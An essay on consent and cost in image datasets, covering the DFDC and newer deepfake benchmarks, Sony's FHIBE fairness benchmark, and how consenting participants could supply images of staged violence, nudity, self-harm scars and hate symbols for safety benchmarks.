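*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook hired 3,426 actors to build a dataset of deepfakes, here meaning videos in which a neural network has replaced one person's face with another's. Before filming, the actors agreed that researchers would use their videos for machine learning and that software might alter their faces. They made about 14 videos each, indoors and outdoors, without professional lighting or make-up.

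The released dataset has about 128,000 clips, of which 104,500 are fakes. It includes only 960 of the actors because the team ran out of time and computing power. Still, no earlier deepfake dataset had more than 100 people who had consented, and several had none. Dolhansky and colleagues don't report what the actors were paid. Computing was also a large expense, because training the models for the main face-swapping method took 18 years of processor time, spread over more than 800 graphics chips.

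A face swap involves two people, and both need to consent. For the DeeperForensics dataset, 100 paid actors supplied the new faces. But *KoDF* (2021), which presents a rival dataset, points out that the videos these faces were swapped into came from YouTube without explicit consent.

#### Results on videos from the internet

Facebook used the dataset for a competition that drew 2,114 teams. It ranked their detectors on 10,000 hidden clips, half with actors and half from the internet. On the internet clips, the best detectors reached an AUC of 0.734. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real video, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

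The winning detector's log loss, an error measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes, was 0.20 on the actors' clips and 0.66 on the internet clips. A program that gave every clip a 50% chance of being fake would score 0.69. The detector was therefore of some use for ranking internet videos, but its probabilities were hardly better than a constant guess.

The use of consenting actors probably matters less to this drop than the size of the dataset and the methods used to make the fakes. Dolhansky and colleagues note that detectors trained on FaceForensics++, which was made from YouTube videos, also usually failed on real deepfakes.

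Facebook released the hidden clips with actors but not those from the internet, whose subjects had presumably not consented. This is a sensible arrangement for other safety datasets too. Everyone can train on pictures of people who consented, and the results can be tested on a small private set of real cases.

#### Newer deepfake datasets

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected media that people had flagged as possibly fake on social media or submitted to TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. The benchmark has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. Open-source detectors' AUC was 45–50% lower than on older test sets, and none scored above 0.58 without further training. Commercial systems did better, but *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that none reached 90% accuracy.

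This realism meant giving up consent from the people shown. When discussing the ethics of collection, Chandra and colleagues cite TrueMedia.org's terms of use, which told users that nothing they shared would be private. But those users were often journalists checking suspicious videos, and they couldn't consent on behalf of the people in them.

In the same passage, the team states that, as far as it knows, the dataset contains no personal identification information, such as email addresses or medical records. Yet the team deliberately removed images and videos without photorealistic faces, so almost every remaining picture shows a face that could identify someone. A politician in a fake speech may lose little from another copy and may welcome better detectors, but each new copy of a fake nude repeats the harm to the private person it depicts. A benchmark of this kind should at least separate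 fake nudes of private people from fake speeches by politicians, and keep the nudes on a locked server.

Researchers still make deepfake datasets with consent. For *BabelFake* (2026), participants recorded short videos after signing a form that explained the risks and their right to have the data deleted. The researchers also promised in the form that the fakes would be benign. This excludes forged confessions and fake nudes from the tests, but that may not matter much if a detector relies on traces of manipulation rather than on what the video shows. If the consent form allows it, researchers can also run each new generator on the same footage, so such a dataset need not go out of date as quickly as the one from 2020.

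### FHIBE

Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) tests whether vision models work equally well for different groups of people. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes its 10,318 photographs of 1,981 adults, taken in 81 countries and areas.

#### Recruitment and consent

Sony recruited participants through data vendors, companies that find and pay crowd workers. According to the project's datasheet, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), participants had to be adults and pass a short English test, because the forms were in English. Sony excluded adults whose illness or disability might leave them unable to protect themselves from abuse. It also excluded residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions and four American states, probably for legal reasons.

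Before signing, participants learned that Sony would publish their pictures and that strangers might misuse them, for example for deepfakes or fake dating profiles. Anyone else who posed in a picture had to sign as well. Sony used an image generator to paint over bystanders and details such as number plates, and staff checked every picture by hand. Vendors couldn't reward people for recruiting friends or guide them through the sign-up, because either could make people feel pressured or rushed.

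#### Withdrawal

Participants can withdraw at any time, for any reason, and keep their payment. Sony verifies their identity, removes their pictures within 30 days and publishes a new version of the dataset, replacing the pictures with similar ones if it can find any. It then emails all users, which it can do because they have to register, and tells them to delete the previous version. Sony will not keep anyone's data for more than 20 years.

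Withdrawal doesn't affect papers or software that others have already produced, and the participants were told so. But Sony forbids using FHIBE to train models, except to measure or reduce bias, so probably few models have been trained on a withdrawn picture. Sony still has to trust users to delete their copies. A team with more sensitive pictures could avoid that problem by running models on its own server, as in the proposed data trust.

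#### Pay and cost

Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to the people pictured was 12 times that. The pictures cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost another $450,000. That comes to about $74 per published picture, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers.

Sony paid for many pictures that it couldn't use. It collected 28,703 and rejected 5,855, about a fifth, because of problems with the consent or copyright forms. Someone therefore has to read the forms, as well as make sure there is one on file for every picture.

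Sony also removed 3,848 pictures that looked suspicious, for example because they appeared elsewhere online. Participants could send in old photographs, so some may have submitted pictures of other people to earn the fee. The team then searched by hand for 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found pictures of 14 online. At that rate, about 57 of the people it didn't check would also have pictures online. Some of these people had probably posted their own photographs, but nobody can be sure that everyone in FHIBE consented.

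#### Diversity

Xiang and colleagues used the Vendi score to compare FHIBE with other datasets. The score is higher when the pictures in a collection differ more from one another.

| Dataset | Consent of people shown | Vendi score | Share of images from Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIAP | No | 151.2 | 1.7% |
| FACET | No | 93.5 | 2.8% |
| COCO | No | 86.2 | 3.0% |
| FHIBE | Yes | 69.6 | 44.7% |
| CCv2 | Yes | 41.9 | 0% |
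| CCv1 | Yes | 28.7 | 0% |

Datasets made with consent seem to be somewhat less visually varied, since people who take pictures for a project tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the frame. Models also did better on Sony's FHIBE than on scraped datasets in many tasks, so a test made only of such pictures may overstate how well models perform. But paying people directly let Sony include many participants from regions that scraped datasets barely cover.

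### The price of a harmful-image benchmark

UnsafeBench has 1,832 unsafe real images. At FHIBE's average cost, replacing them with pictures of people who consented would cost about $135,000. If a team had to repeat all of Sony's fixed costs, the total would be about $505,000. Participants in harmful pictures would also need more support and probably higher pay. A large AI company could afford this, but most university groups could not and would have to share a collection.

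Collecting a training set as large as NudeNet (700,000 pictures) with consent would cost about $21 million, excluding fixed costs. The claim that consent is impractical is therefore fairly strong for huge training sets but weak for benchmarks, where the case for real images is strongest.

Besides money, risk to participants is a difficulty. Sony banned nudity, violence and hate symbols from FHIBE, so its review board could treat taking part as a minimal risk. The same process might work for some kinds of harmful pictures but not others.

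#### Staged violence

Actors stage fights professionally, and make-up artists can produce convincing wounds. The Deepfake Detection Challenge shows that a company can hire thousands of people to perform in ordinary places without professional lighting. A few hundred actors with cheap phones could therefore produce a decent range of staged assaults. They couldn't supply evidence of real events, which some tests need, and their falls and blows might look too tidy. Comparing the staged images with a small private set of real ones would show how much these limitations matter.

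Consent to staged images is fairly reliable if actors can stop a scene at any time and see the pictures before release. Agreeing in advance isn't enough, because somebody who has survived an assault may find a scene more upsetting than they expected. The actor who plays the attacker also takes a risk, because a copied picture may look like proof of a crime. Covering that actor's face would usually have little effect on the test.

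#### Adult nudity

Performers already sell nude pictures, so finding willing adults shouldn't be hard. Stock agencies are less useful, because a standard release excludes pornographic use.

FHIBE's way of collecting pictures would be unsafe for nudes. If someone else had sent in the pictures of 3.5% of the people in a collection of 1,000 people, 35 would be victims of image-based sexual abuse. A team collecting nudes should therefore check each person's identity and age in a live conversation, and preferably have new pictures taken for the project. It should also speak to performers without a manager or studio present and pay them directly.

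Pay is the hardest problem. Twelve times the minimum wage is generous for a photograph in a park, but the same rate for a nude photograph could persuade someone who is behind on rent to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse, since the image may circulate for the rest of their life. It would help to have a waiting period of a week or two between the offer and signing, and to adopt Sony's rule that people who withdraw keep the money.

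#### Self-harm scars

Some adults with healed self-harm scars would probably contribute pictures, particularly if they thought this might help others. Excluding all of them as vulnerable would be unfair, since a person who hurt themselves at sixteen may be able to make this decision at thirty. Someone in crisis may not be able to, and a clinician who doesn't work for the project should have the chance to advise against taking part.

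A team must never pay for photographs of fresh wounds, because that would reward people for injuring themselves. Paying per picture or by the severity of the scars creates the same risk. The team should pay one fixed sum for photographs of healed scars and reject any taken after it announced the project. It could use make-up to simulate the fresh cuts that a detector also needs to recognise.

Participants may become distressed later, when they see a photo of their arm labelled "self-harm" or start a job where a colleague might recognise it. The right to withdraw therefore matters more here than in FHIBE, and the team should remind participants of it every year instead of waiting for them to get in touch.

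#### Hate symbols

Permission is easiest to get for pictures of hate symbols, because most of them don't need to show an identifiable person. A team can photograph flags, stickers and graffiti it has made, and temporary tattoos on actors whose faces are out of the frame. Former extremists might contribute pictures of their real tattoos, perhaps before having the tattoos removed, though a distinctive one could still identify them to members of the groups they left.

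Memes that attack a group are harder to make with paid participants, because the picture often has to show someone who appears to belong to that group. Someone from the group may agree to take part to help improve detection and still be hurt by the finished meme. The team should show each person the actual captions before they sign, and pay them the same even if they reject some. If too few people accept a caption, the team can use a generated face instead.
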